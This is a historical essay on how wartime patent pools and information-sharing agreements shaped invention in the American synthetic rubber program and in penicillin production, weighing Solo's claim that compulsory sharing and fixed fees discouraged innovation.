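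The rival has no strong reason to promote its process either, because it can collect at most $125,000 from this plant whether the process saves one cent a pound or five. The ceiling protected the government from large claims, but it also meant that an owner's reward did not depend on how much its invention was worth.

The contract could have fixed this by letting the operator keep a small share of any saving. In this example, a one-eighth share would have given the operator $125,000, exactly enough to cover the lost royalty, and the government would still have saved $875,000. A slightly larger share would have given the operator a reason to look for better processes. But the government would have had to estimate what the plant would have cost without the improvement, and Rubber Reserve had hardly anyone who could do that.

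Solo's argument applies to some companies more than others. The six firms in the petroleum agreement had licensed one another royalty-free, so one of them could presumably adopt another's process without losing money. A newcomer already paying its whole royalty to that group would also lose nothing by switching. The problem was worst for a company that ran its own process and was considering one from outside its group. Such companies often had the most technical skill, and the government most needed them to judge new processes fairly.

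Operators also earned an operating fee on each pound they made, so they had some reason to adopt a process that raised output. If the fee was a quarter of a cent, the operator in the example would earn three-eighths of a cent per pound with its own process, including the royalty, and a quarter of a cent with its rival's. Output would have to rise by half for the rival's process to earn it as much. With a larger fee, a smaller increase would be enough.

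The lack of any gain from adopting a competitor's process seems more likely to have done harm than the risk to an operator's own royalty. Solo names no operator that turned down a better process to protect its royalty, and $125,000 a year was not much money to Standard Oil or Shell. Managers also had wartime reasons to cooperate that were not in any contract. But rebuilding part of a working plant around a competitor's process would have brought the operator trouble and delay without profit. A company that hoped to buy the plant it ran after the war had another reason to prefer its own patents, and Solo notes that operators were free to build their own patented changes into these plants.

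The royalty also gave companies little reason to invent, since a company's payment stayed the same whether it improved the process or did nothing. Solo thought officials had confused paying companies with motivating them.

### One technical adviser

Under the styrene agreement and the general butadiene agreement, companies exchanged information through the technical adviser. They had to give him technical information, and he could pass any part of it to another company if he thought it "necessary or desirable", or refuse to do so. In theory this was a sensible compromise, because a company could tell a neutral expert things it would not want to send straight to a competitor, and he could release only what another plant needed.

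In practice, a company had to ask for the information it wanted, so it had to know that the information existed. If one plant's catalyst kept failing, for example, and engineers at a rival's plant had found out why, the first company could not request a report it had never heard of, and the rival had no duty to guess that the report would help. Companies could not search one another's data, and they had to justify each request separately.

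The adviser was Edward Weidlein, director of the Mellon Institute in Pittsburgh. He served under all the agreements that used an adviser, mediated patent claims, and acted as Rubber Reserve's technical consultant. He did all of this part-time, and for a while he was the agency's entire technical staff. Weidlein told Conant's committee that he had asked more than once for an adequate staff. Officials from the Office of Petroleum Coordinator, which supervised the oil industry, testified that apart from Weidlein they had seen no technical men at Rubber Reserve before March 1942, and that only three had arrived since. These officials had a reason to complain, because they wanted their own office to have more control over the program, but Conant and colleagues reached much the same view of the staffing.

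Solo concedes that the exchange "worked well enough" among a few large companies. Their experts met on technical committees, so the companies did not need to send every question through Weidlein. The experts probably had a fair idea of what the other companies were working on, and each company had something to offer in return. Five companies form only ten pairs that might need to exchange something, but twenty form 190, and Weidlein could not have kept track of what each one knew and what the others lacked.

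Newcomers were worst off because they had the most to learn but knew too little about what the others had already tried to know what to ask for. A contract to run a plant did not give a company full access to the shared research either. General Tire, a smaller tire maker, agreed in 1943 to operate a government rubber plant at Baytown, Texas, but it was not a party to the cross-license, the compounding agreement or the early research agreements, according to Battisti. It must have received enough instruction to make GR-S to the government's specifications, but it did not have the large companies' standing right to see one another's work.

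As an adviser with no staff and no power to make companies talk, Weidlein also depended on the goodwill of the companies whose information he was supposed to pass on. When the Soviet Union offered early in 1942 to exchange men and information on synthetic rubber, he refused, according to a Justice Department brief. He later told the committee that people in the industry had doubted the idea and that it might have made their cooperation harder to get.

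Conant and colleagues wanted a properly staffed technical division with a full-time head. They also proposed spreading know-how through one or more small pilot plants that would use Standard's catalyst to make butadiene from butylene. People could train there and study the difficulties before the large plants opened. During this kind of training, a visiting engineer can notice something useful that he would never have thought to request.

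The GR-S side of the program came closer to this. Rubber Reserve circulated technical committee reports and tire test results to fixed lists of named people at the participating companies, who had agreed to keep them secret. These people did not have to know what a report contained in order to receive it. Solo's criticism is therefore stronger for butadiene and styrene, where the adviser was the main channel, than for the rubber itself.

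According to the Library of Congress's *Technical Reports and Standards*, Rubber Reserve praised the cooperation between industry and government in its own reports, while Solo described a wasteful struggle between oil companies and officials without technical training. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Rubber Reserve dealt mostly with large companies that could talk to one another, and the complaints Solo took seriously came largely from firms outside that group.

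### Paying for research, and the duty to disclose it

Before Rubber Reserve would repay a company's research costs, the company also had to sign a patent agreement. This let Rubber Reserve, and others it chose, use any resulting invention in synthetic rubber without fear of a patent suit. Rubber Reserve made similar agreements with universities. These agreements gave Rubber Reserve rights to inventions it had paid for, but a company could also use what it had learned from the program to make discoveries with its own money.

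A postwar contract with General Tire was meant to close that gap. The company signed it in January 1950, and it applied retroactively from the start of 1949. *General Tire & Rubber Co. v. Firestone Tire & Rubber Co.* (Edwards 1973), the appeals court's opinion in the case that Battisti had tried, describes its main terms. General Tire had to send monthly reports and a well-informed representative to meetings. It also had to report everything it learned within the contract's field, even if the government had not paid for the work, and license it without royalty to the government's "nominees", the other companies in the research program. When asked, it had to supply any further information they needed to use its reports, except its knowledge of compounding.

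In June 1949, General Tire's chemists began mixing large amounts of oil into a synthetic rubber that was too tough for ordinary factory machinery. The mixture made excellent tire treads and used less rubber. The company never disclosed the work under its contract. It announced the invention in November 1950 and offered to sell it to the government for $60 million. In early 1951, government researchers tried to work out for themselves what it was.

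The courts later considered whether Firestone, one of the nominees, could use the invention free. Battisti ruled in 1972 that it could not, because General Tire had paid for the work itself and because the invention concerned tire treads, which he classed as compounding. Edwards and his colleagues on the appeals court reversed him on this point in 1973. They held that the invention was a masterbatch, a mixture of rubber with some but not all of the ingredients of the final compound, and that the contract expressly covered one type of masterbatch. They also held that it didn't matter who had paid, because General Tire had promised to share its private research in the field too.

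The appeals court had the better reading of the promise to share private research, which the contract states plainly. Distinguishing a masterbatch from a finished compound was harder, which let General Tire argue that it had owed the government nothing. Goodyear, Goodrich and Uniroyal (formerly United States Rubber) had settled their cases with General Tire before the appeals court found that a nominee could use the invention free of charge. The government had sold its rubber plants in 1955, eighteen years before the ruling.

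## Whether the rubber pool produced new technology, and how it ended

The rubber agreements gave the companies that ran government plants cheap or free use of one another's inventions, but little reason to invent more. Solo thought this ruined the government's research program, while its officials thought the program had done very well. They disagreed over a handful of inventions from the ten years after the war.

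### What the plants made during the war

Rubber Reserve had to produce rubber before it could focus on invention, and production started slowly. The Rubber Survey Committee, chaired by Bernard Baruch, had called for 450,000 long tons of GR-S in 1943, the year it expected the worst shortage, and the plants made 181,470. They made 217,235 tons of synthetic rubber of all types, against a target of 596,000. Solo calls this a failure that did no great harm because the Allies put off invading France until 1944. He is right that the plants missed their targets, but by 1945 they were making enough butadiene for about 725,000 tons of GR-S a year, far sooner than the dozen years the committee thought normal for such an industry.

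Most of the early output came from technology that already worked. Plants using alcohol made more than four-fifths of the butadiene in 1943, and in the summer of 1944 they ran at nearly twice their rated capacity. The newer petroleum processes ran late because they needed equipment, engineers and butylene that aviation gasoline production also required. Butyl did worst. Standard Oil had to redesign much of its process, and output in 1943 was 1,373 tons instead of the planned 60,000.

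Solo concluded that planners in an emergency should prefer simple, proven processes and discount what experts promise about new ones. If he was right, the lack of invention before 1945 is a weak criticism of the pool. Its members mainly needed to copy methods that worked, and an improvement that interrupted production could easily have lost more rubber than it gained.

### A research program open to every operator

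The government also funded research, and continued to long after the war. By June 1952 it had spent $40,895,839. Companies received $24.4 million of this, including about $13 million for the Big Four tire makers. Universities received $12.9 million, but well over half of that went to the University of Akron to run a laboratory for the government. The other $3.6 million went mostly to research institutes and the National Bureau of Standards.

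The program had two aims. The armed forces wanted a synthetic rubber that did not overheat in heavy truck and aircraft tires, which still needed natural rubber. Officials also wanted to make GR-S good and cheap enough to keep selling once natural rubber was available again, so that private companies would eventually buy the plants.

Committees of company and university representatives assigned the projects, and all the companies running GR-S plants could use the results without paying royalties. The Library of Congress counted about 8,000 technical reports from the research. The researchers also shared expensive facilities, which Paul Greer, a chemical engineer who joined the program in 1943 and headed its research from 1950 to 1955, described in an interview, *Paul S. Greer* (Greer and Morris, 1985). The Akron laboratory could make a new rubber in amounts ranging from a test tube to several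 hundred gallons. If the rubber looked promising, a tire company made it into tires and a government fleet tested them on the road, at public expense.

### Why Solo expected little invention

Solo published his explanation of the program's failure while the government still owned the plants, in *Research and Development in the Synthetic Rubber Industry* (1954), and summarized it in his later study for the Senate. It rests on four premises:

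1. An operator earned the same fee and the same royalty whether it improved its process or not.
2. A company with a government research contract could not keep what it discovered in the contract's field, because its rivals would get the discovery free.
3. Companies do creative research only when competition or the hope of profit drives them. Without either, they carry out their assigned tasks competently and stop there.
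4. Nobody in the government supplied a substitute. The people who ran the program also received its money, and no official's career depended on the results.

The spending figures give some support to the fourth premise. Oliver Burke ran the research program until 1950, then left and set up a research company, which had received $243,091 from the program by mid-1952. The Mellon Institute, whose director Edward Weidlein had been Rubber Reserve's technical adviser, received $1.4 million. Neither payment is evidence of wrongdoing, but a committee of recipients was unlikely to cut off another recipient for doing dull work.

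If all four premises hold, companies inside the program should have done routine work, and the inventions should have come from outside. Solo believed this happened. He named four substantial companies that had no government research contract before about 1950: General Tire, Phillips Petroleum, Dow Chemical and Polymer Corporation, which the Canadian government owned but ran for profit. He credited them with both major advances in synthetic rubber since the war and most of the significant minor ones.

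In 1953 the RFC defended the program by citing two major contributions, cold rubber and oil-extended rubber. Solo argued that both had come from outsiders, which would leave officials little to claim for the program.

### Cold rubber

When butadiene and styrene react at a lower temperature, they form more regular chains and less gel, a cross-linked material that makes rubber hard to process. Tires with treads of this cold rubber and improved carbon black, a soot-like powder that strengthens the tire, were said to run 10 to 30 percent farther than tires with natural rubber treads. But the reaction slows in the cold, so chemists needed a more active catalyst and the plants needed refrigeration.

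Goodrich knew about cold rubber before the war. Its research chiefs told Solo that the company had held nine patents covering a complete process, had put them all into the pool, and had suggested that the government make cold rubber from the start. Officials rejected the idea because refrigeration machinery was scarce. The wartime head of rubber research gave Solo a different reason: manufacturers did not want to adjust to another new material during a crisis. Either was a good reason to wait until 1945.

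Goodrich's behavior after 1945 is much better evidence for Solo's argument. The company did no more work on cold rubber, and its researchers told Solo that they had not been interested. Their contract covered GR-S, so Goodrich could neither profit from an improvement nor save it for later. They did the projects they were assigned and sent in their reports. The pool had made Goodrich's nine patents free to every company in the GR-S program, so patents were not the obstacle, but Solo found no operator that adopted the process.

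Phillips turned the German method for making cold rubber into a working process. American teams had come back from Germany in 1945 with reports that IG Farben's chemists had worked out the theory of cold rubber and made it in the laboratory. Phillips produced butadiene but did not run a GR-S plant, and it hoped to enter the business with better know-how than the companies already in it. It tried the process in a pilot plant and arranged for tire tests. In Solo's account, the RFC was desperate for a useful line of research and followed Phillips only in 1949.

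Greer regarded cold rubber as the program's own main achievement. Researchers in Minnesota had worked on it before the war ended, and the program's chemists then looked for a recipe that would react quickly at low temperature without spoiling the rubber. By the end of 1949, half the capacity then operating made cold rubber. That would have been fast if the program had taken up the idea only that year, but the conversion was not difficult because engineers only had to pass chilled brine or ammonia around the reactors and could leave the rest of the plant unchanged.

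The two men also disagree about whether Phillips was an outsider. Greer said that in 1947 Phillips was making experimental rubber in its pilot plant under a research agreement with the government. Solo says it had no research contract, but his own spending table shows $1.34 million going to Phillips by June 1952. If the company signed only in 1950, it must have received an average of more than $500,000 a year, which is more than United States Rubber, the best paid of the Big Four, averaged over the whole decade. An earlier agreement therefore seems more likely, though it is not certain, because Greer was recalling events 38 years later and defending his own program. If he was right, public money may have helped pay for Solo's first example of private enterprise.

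### Oil-extended rubber

Long chains make rubber strong but also too stiff for tire factories to work. GR-S plants therefore added a chemical that kept the chains short, which made the rubber softer but weaker. Emmet Pfau, a young chemist at Goodrich, thought it better to leave the chains long and soften the rubber with oil, which was also much cheaper than butadiene or styrene. Solo estimates that the process gave a better tread rubber with raw materials that cost perhaps 20 percent less.

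Pfau's laboratory experiments went well, but Goodrich's managers were not interested. Technical objections were easy to find (the oil might seep through the tire and damage its fabric, for example), and Goodrich would have gained little under its contract by answering them. Pfau took the idea to General Tire, which hired him.

If General Tire used the process in the government plant it ran, its operating agreement would oblige it to tell the RFC. The company developed the process with Polymer in Canada instead, to keep a valuable invention out of the pool. This is a clear example of how a duty to share can change a company's behavior.

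In October 1950, with the Korean War driving up the price of natural rubber, General Tire's representatives told Greer's office that they could make 22 percent more rubber without using more of any scarce material. They would not explain how until the government agreed to pay. Early in 1951, Goodyear brought in a method that used stiffer rubber and more oil, and the government tried it in a plant and put it into production. Solo says that officials had deduced what General Tire was doing and commissioned another tire company to develop a rival process, while Greer remembered Goodyear coming forward on its own. In both accounts, the program caught up within months of officials learning that an improvement was possible.

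The program had already seen the result three years earlier. In October 1947 a tire company in Iowa was making test tires from a cold rubber, supplied by Phillips, that was so stiff and hard to mix that the company added about 20 percent oil instead of the usual 5. The tires did rather well on the test fleet, but nobody followed this up because customers wanted natural rubber. Greer suspected that General Tire had noticed the test and worked from it. The test supports the program's claim to have been first, but it makes the program's judgment look worse, because its researchers had a major improvement in their files and it was a company hoping for a patent that recognized its value.

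The pool did contribute to General Tire's oil-extension process, however. According to Greer, oil extension works only with cold rubber, because ordinary GR-S forms too much gel when its chains grow long. The program was then introducing cold rubber across the industry.

General Tire lost its claim against Firestone in the United States because of its research contract, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 1974. But the contract had no bearing on its British patent, which the Court of Appeal in London held valid and infringed in *General Tire & Rubber Company v. Firestone Tyre and Rubber Company Limited* (1972). According to the judgment, nobody in the case disputed that industry had adopted the process rapidly after General Tire publicized it in June 1951.

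### Other inventions, and a synthetic "natural" rubber

Solo found the same pattern in smaller advances. General Tire learned to mix carbon black into the rubber while it was still liquid latex, which reduced the need for heavy machinery. Phillips developed a more durable carbon black. Dow and Polymer offered a catalyst that they said would raise the yield of butadiene by 20 percent. The government program had sponsored no work on butadiene yields, apparently out of deference to the oil companies that held the patents. Those companies had no financial reason to do the work either.

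Polymer also solved a problem with butyl inner tubes, which cracked in Canadian winters. It first asked Standard for help, but Standard had no ready answer. Polymer then found that adding oil made the tubes resist cold and cost less. Standard later claimed to have solved the problem too.

This example complicates Solo's argument. Polymer belonged to a government, and its license obliged it to exchange butyl patents and information with Standard. It still invented, because it would lose sales if its customers' tubes cracked. Standard earned a fixed fee and royalty, and it did little with butyl until it owned the plants. Then the tubeless tire threatened its main market, and it brought out a series of improvements. Both companies had to share, but only Polymer had depended on sales during the exchange, so the fixed payments may have discouraged invention more than the sharing did.

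The program's biggest disappointment was its failure to find a full substitute for natural rubber, its main military aim from the beginning, though three of its contractors found one. Goodrich announced in December 1954 that it had made a near duplicate of natural rubber from isoprene, Firestone announced its own version early in 1955, and Goodyear reported another. Goodrich said it had used its own money and that the work fell outside its government contract. The Justice Department sued, arguing that the contract covered all research in its field, whoever paid for it. Greer also thought the government should have had the rights.

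Solo treats this as the clearest proof of his case, because the government had paid for research for a decade without solving the problem, and the companies solved it once they expected to own the answer. He dates the announcements to six months after the sale of the plants. Greer dates Goodrich's and Firestone's announcements to before the sale, but the difference hardly matters because the companies were already negotiating to buy the plants by then.

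A better objection is that Goodrich relied on a new kind of catalyst discovered by the German chemist Karl Ziegler, which the program could not have used in the 1940s. But Firestone used lithium, so Ziegler's discovery does not explain the timing of all three. Greer also recalled that Avery Morton, an MIT chemist funded by the program, had come fairly close to a synthesis like Ziegler's.

### How well Solo's argument holds up

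Four companies are a small sample, and Phillips may not belong in it. Solo also credits the outsiders with ideas that came from elsewhere. Cold rubber came from German laboratories and from Goodrich, and Pfau had his idea for oil extension while working at Goodrich. Solo noticed that neither General Tire nor Phillips produced anything important after joining the program, but the plants were sold only a few years later, which left little time for a second major invention.

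Goodrich is a better test than the comparison between insiders and outsiders, because its scientists were equally capable throughout. The company understood cold rubber and had early results on oil extension, but it developed neither while its contract required it to share them. It then paid for its own work on synthetic natural rubber and tried to patent the result. One company cannot prove a general rule, but Goodrich acted very much as Solo's theory predicts.

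His theory applies less well to the universities. University scientists want other people to read and use their results, so a duty to share did not take away their reason to work. The program supported some of the leading chemists of the period, including Peter Debye at Cornell, who had already won a Nobel Prize, and Paul Flory, who won one in 1974. Greer agreed with Morris that the wartime research had laid the foundation of modern polymer science. But Solo complained that nobody had carried the universities' findings into the plants, and he said of the companies' work in the program that "nothing was discovered". The university research cost relatively little, about $5.3 million by mid-1952, excluding the Akron laboratory.

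In *The American Synthetic Rubber Research Program* (1989), a history of the research from 1942 to 1956, Morris judged the cooperative effort "ultimately a failure" and concluded that vigorous competition is the best way to stimulate innovation. He was less sweeping than Solo because he thought government programs can be good at improving existing products, though poor at creating wholly new ones.

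His distinction fits the rubber program fairly well. Cold rubber and oil-extended rubber were better kinds of GR-S, which the program quickly tested and put into production, whoever deserves the credit for the ideas. Synthetic natural rubber was a new product that came from research that companies had tried to keep for themselves. Greer was unmoved by this kind of criticism. Asked what lessons he drew, he said that if the country had to do such a job again, it should do it in much the same way.

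### How the sharing ended

Private companies pressed for an end to the sharing. Solo presumes they wanted to build up their own patents and know-how before the government sold the plants. Rubber Reserve resisted because it depended on the operators for technical progress and did not want to lose its claim to their results. Congress ended the GR-S exchange in 1946. The styrene agreement ended in 1948, and the butadiene and butyl agreements ended in 1952.

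For GR-S, the change came in stages. All inventions the original companies made before March 2, 1946 remained free to any plant buyer that shared its own patents in return. The original companies could charge others a reasonable royalty on inventions they made with their own money over the next three years. From the spring of 1949, Rubber Reserve tried to restore free sharing through research contracts like the one General Tire signed. But these could not cover every line of research, and companies disagreed with the government about what the contracts covered.

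Companies meanwhile continued their private research and kept the extent of their findings secret. Prospective buyers of the plants had to assume that the existing operators were withholding better methods. The plants gained little from this research, because operators still received a fixed fee and had no more reason than before to install improvements. For several years, the government had therefore given up much of the sharing without getting the benefits of competition.

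### Who bought the plants

A government committee drew up a plan to sell the industry in 1946, but the main plants had too few buyers. Only Phillips seemed eager to go into synthetic rubber. Du Pont bought the neoprene plant, and chemical companies bought four of the five styrene plants because styrene had many other uses.

In January 1950 John Steelman, an assistant to President Truman, proposed rules to spread the ownership of the remaining plants. He wanted to limit how much capacity one company could buy, offer easier terms to smaller firms, and get the patent owners to agree on a maximum "reasonable" royalty. The Korean War stopped the sale, and the Eisenhower administration ignored these safeguards when it took up the sale again.

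In August 1953 a law set up a three-member commission to sell the plants. Congress told it to obtain full fair value, protect national security and create a competitive industry. Thirty-five prospective buyers came forward, and after seven months of negotiation the commission recommended a set of sales in January 1955.

The GR-S plants attracted very little competition. Every plant except the one in Los Angeles received a single bid, from the company or companies that already ran it. Shell won the Los Angeles plant, which worked together with styrene and butadiene plants that Shell was also trying to buy. The commission rejected General Tire's bid for its plant as too low, and no other operator then made an offer. Only Standard and its affiliates bid for the butyl plants. Chemical companies competed for some of the butadiene plants because they expected to find other uses for butadiene, but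 all but one of the plants went to a buyer connected with the previous operator.

Solo blames the government's handling of patents for much of this. Standard claimed 163 patents on butyl and 56 on making and recovering butadiene. Phillips announced that anyone who bought a government-owned plant that Phillips had designed would have to pay to use its trade secrets as well as its patents. The commission sent bidders a thick brochure of the wartime agreements but would not say what they meant, so an outsider could not know what it would owe after buying a plant.

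But patents do not explain the bidding very well. Steelman's 1950 report had concluded that buyers of GR-S plants could use the plants' patents without royalty, while buyers of butadiene plants would have to pay. If patents had been the main obstacle, outsiders should have preferred the GR-S plants, but they bid for butadiene plants and not for GR-S plants. The tire makers that ran the GR-S plants also bought much of the rubber, so an outsider would have depended on its competitors as customers. Solo also suggested that the companies might have agreed not to bid against one another, but he offered no evidence.

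The government still got a respectable price for the plants. The commission calculated that the sales brought in about 99 percent of the plants' replacement cost, adjusted for their age. Greer recalled that officials bargained with each company separately and pushed up the bids, and that they held back two plants and later sold them for much more. He believed the plants would have sold for little more than scrap value without cold rubber and oil extension. That is probably an exaggeration, but GR-S would certainly have been harder to sell against natural rubber without those two improvements.

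The companies' research contracts ended with the sale. The National Science Foundation took over the university projects and the Akron laboratory while it wound the program down. When Greer left in 1957, he was the only remaining staff member. That August, Firestone paid about $760,000 for the laboratory, which had cost the government more than $2 million to build.

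## Penicillin: shared fermentation methods and the failed search for a synthesis

American drug companies worked on two ways of making penicillin during the war and shared research on both with their rivals. In fermentation, a mold grows in a nutrient broth and releases the drug into it. In chemical synthesis, chemists build the molecule from simpler ones. By the summer of 1944, fermentation was supplying the Allied armies. The search for a synthesis employed some of the best chemists in America and Britain but yielded only traces of the drug.

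### From shallow pans to deep tanks

Howard Florey's team at Oxford grew the mold on the surface of broth in shallow pans. For each pan, a worker had to add the mold, check for contamination, wait about ten days and drain off the liquid. To double its output, the team needed twice as many pans and people. The broth also contained very little penicillin. Manufacturers measured the drug in units of antibacterial strength. Costello (1966) estimates in *Patents in the Antibiotic Industry* that a million units, equal to a little over half a gram of pure penicillin, took about 210 liters of the early broth.

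In July 1941 Florey and his colleague Norman Heatley brought the problem to the Department of Agriculture's Northern Regional Research Laboratory in Peoria, Illinois. Scientists there had been growing microbes submerged in liquid as part of a search for uses for corn steep liquor, a by-product of making cornstarch. At the first meeting with Florey, Robert Coghill of the laboratory suggested growing the penicillin mold the same way. If the mold could live throughout the broth instead of only on its surface, a company could use very large vessels. A 7,500-gallon tank holds as much as 28,000 one-liter flasks, and a few skilled workers can run it.

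Heatley stayed in Peoria for several months to work on the broth. The laboratory found that corn steep liquor made an excellent food for the mold, and it searched for a more productive strain with researchers at the University of Wisconsin and elsewhere. The Army sent in soil samples from around the world. The best strain came from an aging cantaloupe in a Peoria fruit market, according to the University of Oxford's *Penicillin and the Antibiotic Revolution* (2020), a case study in business history. The cantaloupe mold yielded more penicillin than Fleming's and grew much better in deep vats, which made the laboratory's work on tanks more valuable.

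Penicillin yields rose from 4 units per milliliter of broth in 1941 to 900 in 1944, according to Sampat's *Intellectual property rights and pharmaceuticals* (2015). Public employees did most of the early work behind that increase, and the Department of Agriculture licensed its patents on the production process free to any qualified company.

### Who shared with whom before 1944

The OSRD's Committee on Medical Research met with Merck, Squibb, Pfizer and Lederle, a subsidiary of American Cyanamid, in October and December 1941. The companies agreed to assign at least some of their researchers to penicillin and to share their results with one another through the committee. At the December meeting, the companies received copies of the Peoria laboratory's patent application on deep fermentation.

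The government had given the companies its own methods within six months of Florey's arrival, but it took much longer to get the companies to share theirs. Merck and Squibb had arranged by March 1942 to exchange research findings, and later that year they began trading technical information with the Therapeutic Research Corporation, a joint venture of British drug companies. Pfizer joined them under a formal agreement dated September 30, 1943, according to a Merck executive's letter quoted in Wellcome Collection's archive catalogue entry *MRC/IC(P)/TRC Collaboration*. Pfizer accepted the same obligations as the other two and gained access to the British exchange.

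Each of the three companies had something the others wanted. Pfizer had been growing molds in deep tanks to make citric acid since 1923, and in 1940 it began paying for penicillin research at Columbia University. Merck later told its shareholders that it had started studying penicillin in 1939. Squibb's chemists were unusually good at purifying the drug. The private pact did not help companies that had no results of their own to trade.

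In August 1943 A. N. Richards, the chairman of the Committee on Medical Research, wrote to Vannevar Bush about the seven companies then involved. He reported that Merck and Squibb were sharing information and that Pfizer shared to some extent with Merck. He added, "Otherwise, there is no pooling." Costello quotes the letter as evidence of trouble in the synthesis program, so it may understate how much the companies were telling one another about fermentation. But it shows that the promise of December 1941 had not led to a general exchange; for nearly two years companies had mostly chosen which rivals to help.

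### The War Production Board picks its producers

In the second half of 1943, the War Production Board considered 175 companies as possible penicillin producers and chose about 20, according to Garrison's *Ensuring that intellectual property rights aren't a barrier to scaling-up* (2021), which draws on histories by Neushul, Bud and Quinn. The board looked for experience with penicillin, fermentation or other biological products, and for trained staff and suitable buildings. The Army helped the chosen companies get equipment, and the board's research office worked on problems that were holding up production.

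Albert Elder, who ran the program for the board, wanted the companies to share know-how because one of them might make a drastic improvement that every plant could then use. For example, if 20 plants each made 5 billion units a month and one doubled its yield but kept the method secret, national monthly output would rise from 100 billion units to 105 billion. If all 20 adopted the method, it would rise to 200 billion.

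The board gave the companies the results of government research and asked them to share their own discoveries with one another. Neushul concluded that productive strains and techniques reached every company. Garrison reports that Merck, Pfizer and Squibb were nonetheless reluctant to share everything. These three had the most to lose, and they were already helping one another.

Strains were much easier to share than most industrial know-how, because a company that received a living culture could grow as much of it as it liked without a visit from the engineers who had found it. The rubber companies had nothing equivalent to share. Running a large tank of broth was harder to teach. Workers had to learn how to keep out stray microbes, since a single one could ruin thousands of gallons.

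Pfizer had the most experience with tanks, but it hesitated to use them for penicillin. One participant in a boardroom discussion called the mold "as temperamental as an opera singer", according to *A Case Study in Scientific Coordination*. Tanks used for penicillin also could not make the other chemicals that were earning Pfizer good profits. In the autumn of 1943 the company bought a disused ice factory in Brooklyn, and on March 1, 1944, it opened a plant there with fourteen 7,500-gallon tanks.

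Most other companies had begun with shallow pans. The University of Oxford case study says that the largest of them changed to tanks once they learned of Pfizer's success, and attributes this to free exchange between competitors. That is probably partly true, but by then all four companies at the December 1941 meeting had known about deep fermentation for more than two years, and Merck and Lederle had still started production with the surface method. They may have needed to see a large plant work before they would pay for one.

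### How much they made

Penicillin was still very scarce in 1943. That December Scientific American's *Penicillin Poses Production Problems* put its cost at about $18,000 a pound. By June 1944 American companies were making about 100 billion units a month, and a year later about 650 billion. Manufacturers prepared 2.3 million doses for the Normandy landings, according to National Geographic's *How World War II Put Penicillin into Every Pharmacy*. Civilian hospitals could buy limited amounts from June 1944, and by the summer of 1945 most Americans could get the drug at a pharmacy.

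Better yields made this possible. At 4 units per milliliter, the output of June 1945 would have required more than 160 million liters of broth. At 900 units, about 720,000 liters would have been enough, less than twice what Pfizer's fourteen tanks could hold. The actual volume must have been larger, because not every plant matched the best yields and all of them lost some penicillin in purification.

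The companies produced very unequal amounts of penicillin. According to Costello's figures, Pfizer made 44.4 percent of the American total in 1944, followed by Commercial Solvents with 18.2 percent and Squibb with 14.4 percent. Merck made 4.3 percent and no other company reached 3 percent. Merck had been one of the two largest producers in the first four months of the year, so it seems to have fallen behind as the tanks came into use.

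Sharing alone does not seem to explain these figures. Merck had a formal agreement with Pfizer and had studied mold fermentation itself, yet it made about a tenth as much penicillin. Commercial Solvents was not in the pact, but it had experience running large tanks because it made industrial solvents by fermentation. The two leading producers were both fermentation companies before they were drug companies. Sharing gave every company the same mold and much the same instructions, but those that already knew how to run tanks produced far more penicillin with them.

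### The bargain over synthesis

Many chemists in 1943 expected fermentation to be a stopgap. Merck had seen chemists learn to synthesize vitamins that companies had been extracting from natural materials at great expense, and it reasoned that the same would happen with penicillin. A company that built a fermentation plant might then be left with useless tanks. The first company to synthesize the drug could also hope to patent the process, whereas nobody could patent natural penicillin and the government owned key patents on growing it in tanks.

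This gave the companies a reason to keep their chemistry secret just when Bush and Richards wanted them to pool it. In early October 1943 Richards wrote to company presidents about a joint program, and they replied with their terms over the following weeks. Swann cites separate replies from Abbott, Lilly, Parke-Davis, Upjohn and Winthrop. Merck, Squibb and Pfizer, whose pact was three weeks old, worked out a common position and sent it through Merck's president.

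Both the OSRD and the companies had bargaining power. The OSRD held reports from British and university chemists and would share them only with companies that signed contracts. It could also advise the War Production Board to deny a company priority for supplies and equipment. But the contracts closely followed the companies' own proposals, so Costello goes too far in concluding that the companies had little choice.

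Bush then had to choose the contractors. On November 17 he invited Hans Clarke, a biochemist at Columbia, to lead a committee that would survey the country's chemists and recommend companies. The committee reported on November 19, three days before Coghill, one of its three members, accepted his invitation. Swann suggests that the members may have relied on what they already knew about the industry, which seems a generous explanation given those dates.

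The OSRD signed with eight companies, one of which, Winthrop, worked jointly with Heyden Chemical. It also signed with Cornell and the University of Michigan. Costello gives a list of nine companies that includes Shell Development. The contracts were nearly identical, and their main terms were as follows:

- Each contractor reported its findings to the OSRD, which passed them on to the other contractors.
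- The companies paid for their own research.
- The government received free licenses, for military and national defense purposes, to all patents that came out of the work.
- If a discovery owed something to the exchange of information, the OSRD decided which of the contributors would own the patent.
- The OSRD could require the owner of a patent to license other organizations, including ones that had contributed nothing, in return for a reasonable royalty.

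Suppose Squibb reported a way to purify a fragment of the penicillin molecule, and Merck used it to complete a synthesis. Merck would probably have owned the result under ordinary patent law, and Squibb would have regretted sharing its method, but the OSRD could give Squibb a share under the contract. A company therefore had some reason to report useful findings promptly, if it trusted the OSRD to recognize their value later.

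Unlike the companies in the GR-S pool, the penicillin contractors could still hope to own a valuable patent, although the license clause prevented the owner from excluding everyone else.

The companies also declined the OSRD's offer to cover their research costs, unlike the rubber companies, which had accepted public money. Costello thinks that a company that funded its own research expected a stronger claim when the OSRD divided the patents, and that once one company had refused the money, the others had to refuse it too. He adds that they could expect to recover the cost in the price the government paid them for penicillin. If so, the public still paid for the research but got weaker rights to the results.

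### The exchange with Britain

British chemists were also trying to synthesize penicillin, and the Medical Research Council, the British government's medical research body, held a conference on the subject in London on October 27, 1943. The council set up a committee to receive progress reports from British groups, while American contractors sent theirs to the Committee on Medical Research. The two governments then exchanged reports, extending to all the contractors an arrangement that Merck and Squibb had had privately for a year.

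The exchange covered production as well as synthesis. Wellcome Collection's *Penicillin* file from one British drug company includes Merck's summaries of its development and microbiological work in 1944, so British companies could read about an American competitor's production research during the war.

British companies could not do much with the information they received. American companies made forty times as much penicillin as British ones in 1944, according to the University of Oxford case study. British producers had copied the surface method used in Florey's department, the Dunn School, with whatever equipment they could find. The Royal Navy grew mold in empty gin bottles, and Glaxo used milk churns. Britain was short of workers and materials, and German bombers were attacking its cities. By the time British companies could have applied what they were reading, they had already invested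 in the older surface method.

### Why the chemists failed

The chemists had set out to synthesize penicillin without knowing its structure or, at first, even which elements it contained. Penicillin contains sulfur, but the Oxford group left it out of its published formulas, although one of its own tests for sulfur had given a positive result. Swann suggests that the group may have trusted earlier publications that ruled sulfur out, as Squibb's chemists had done. Sharing results could therefore spread mistakes as well as discoveries, because a group had less reason to check a question it believed someone else had settled.

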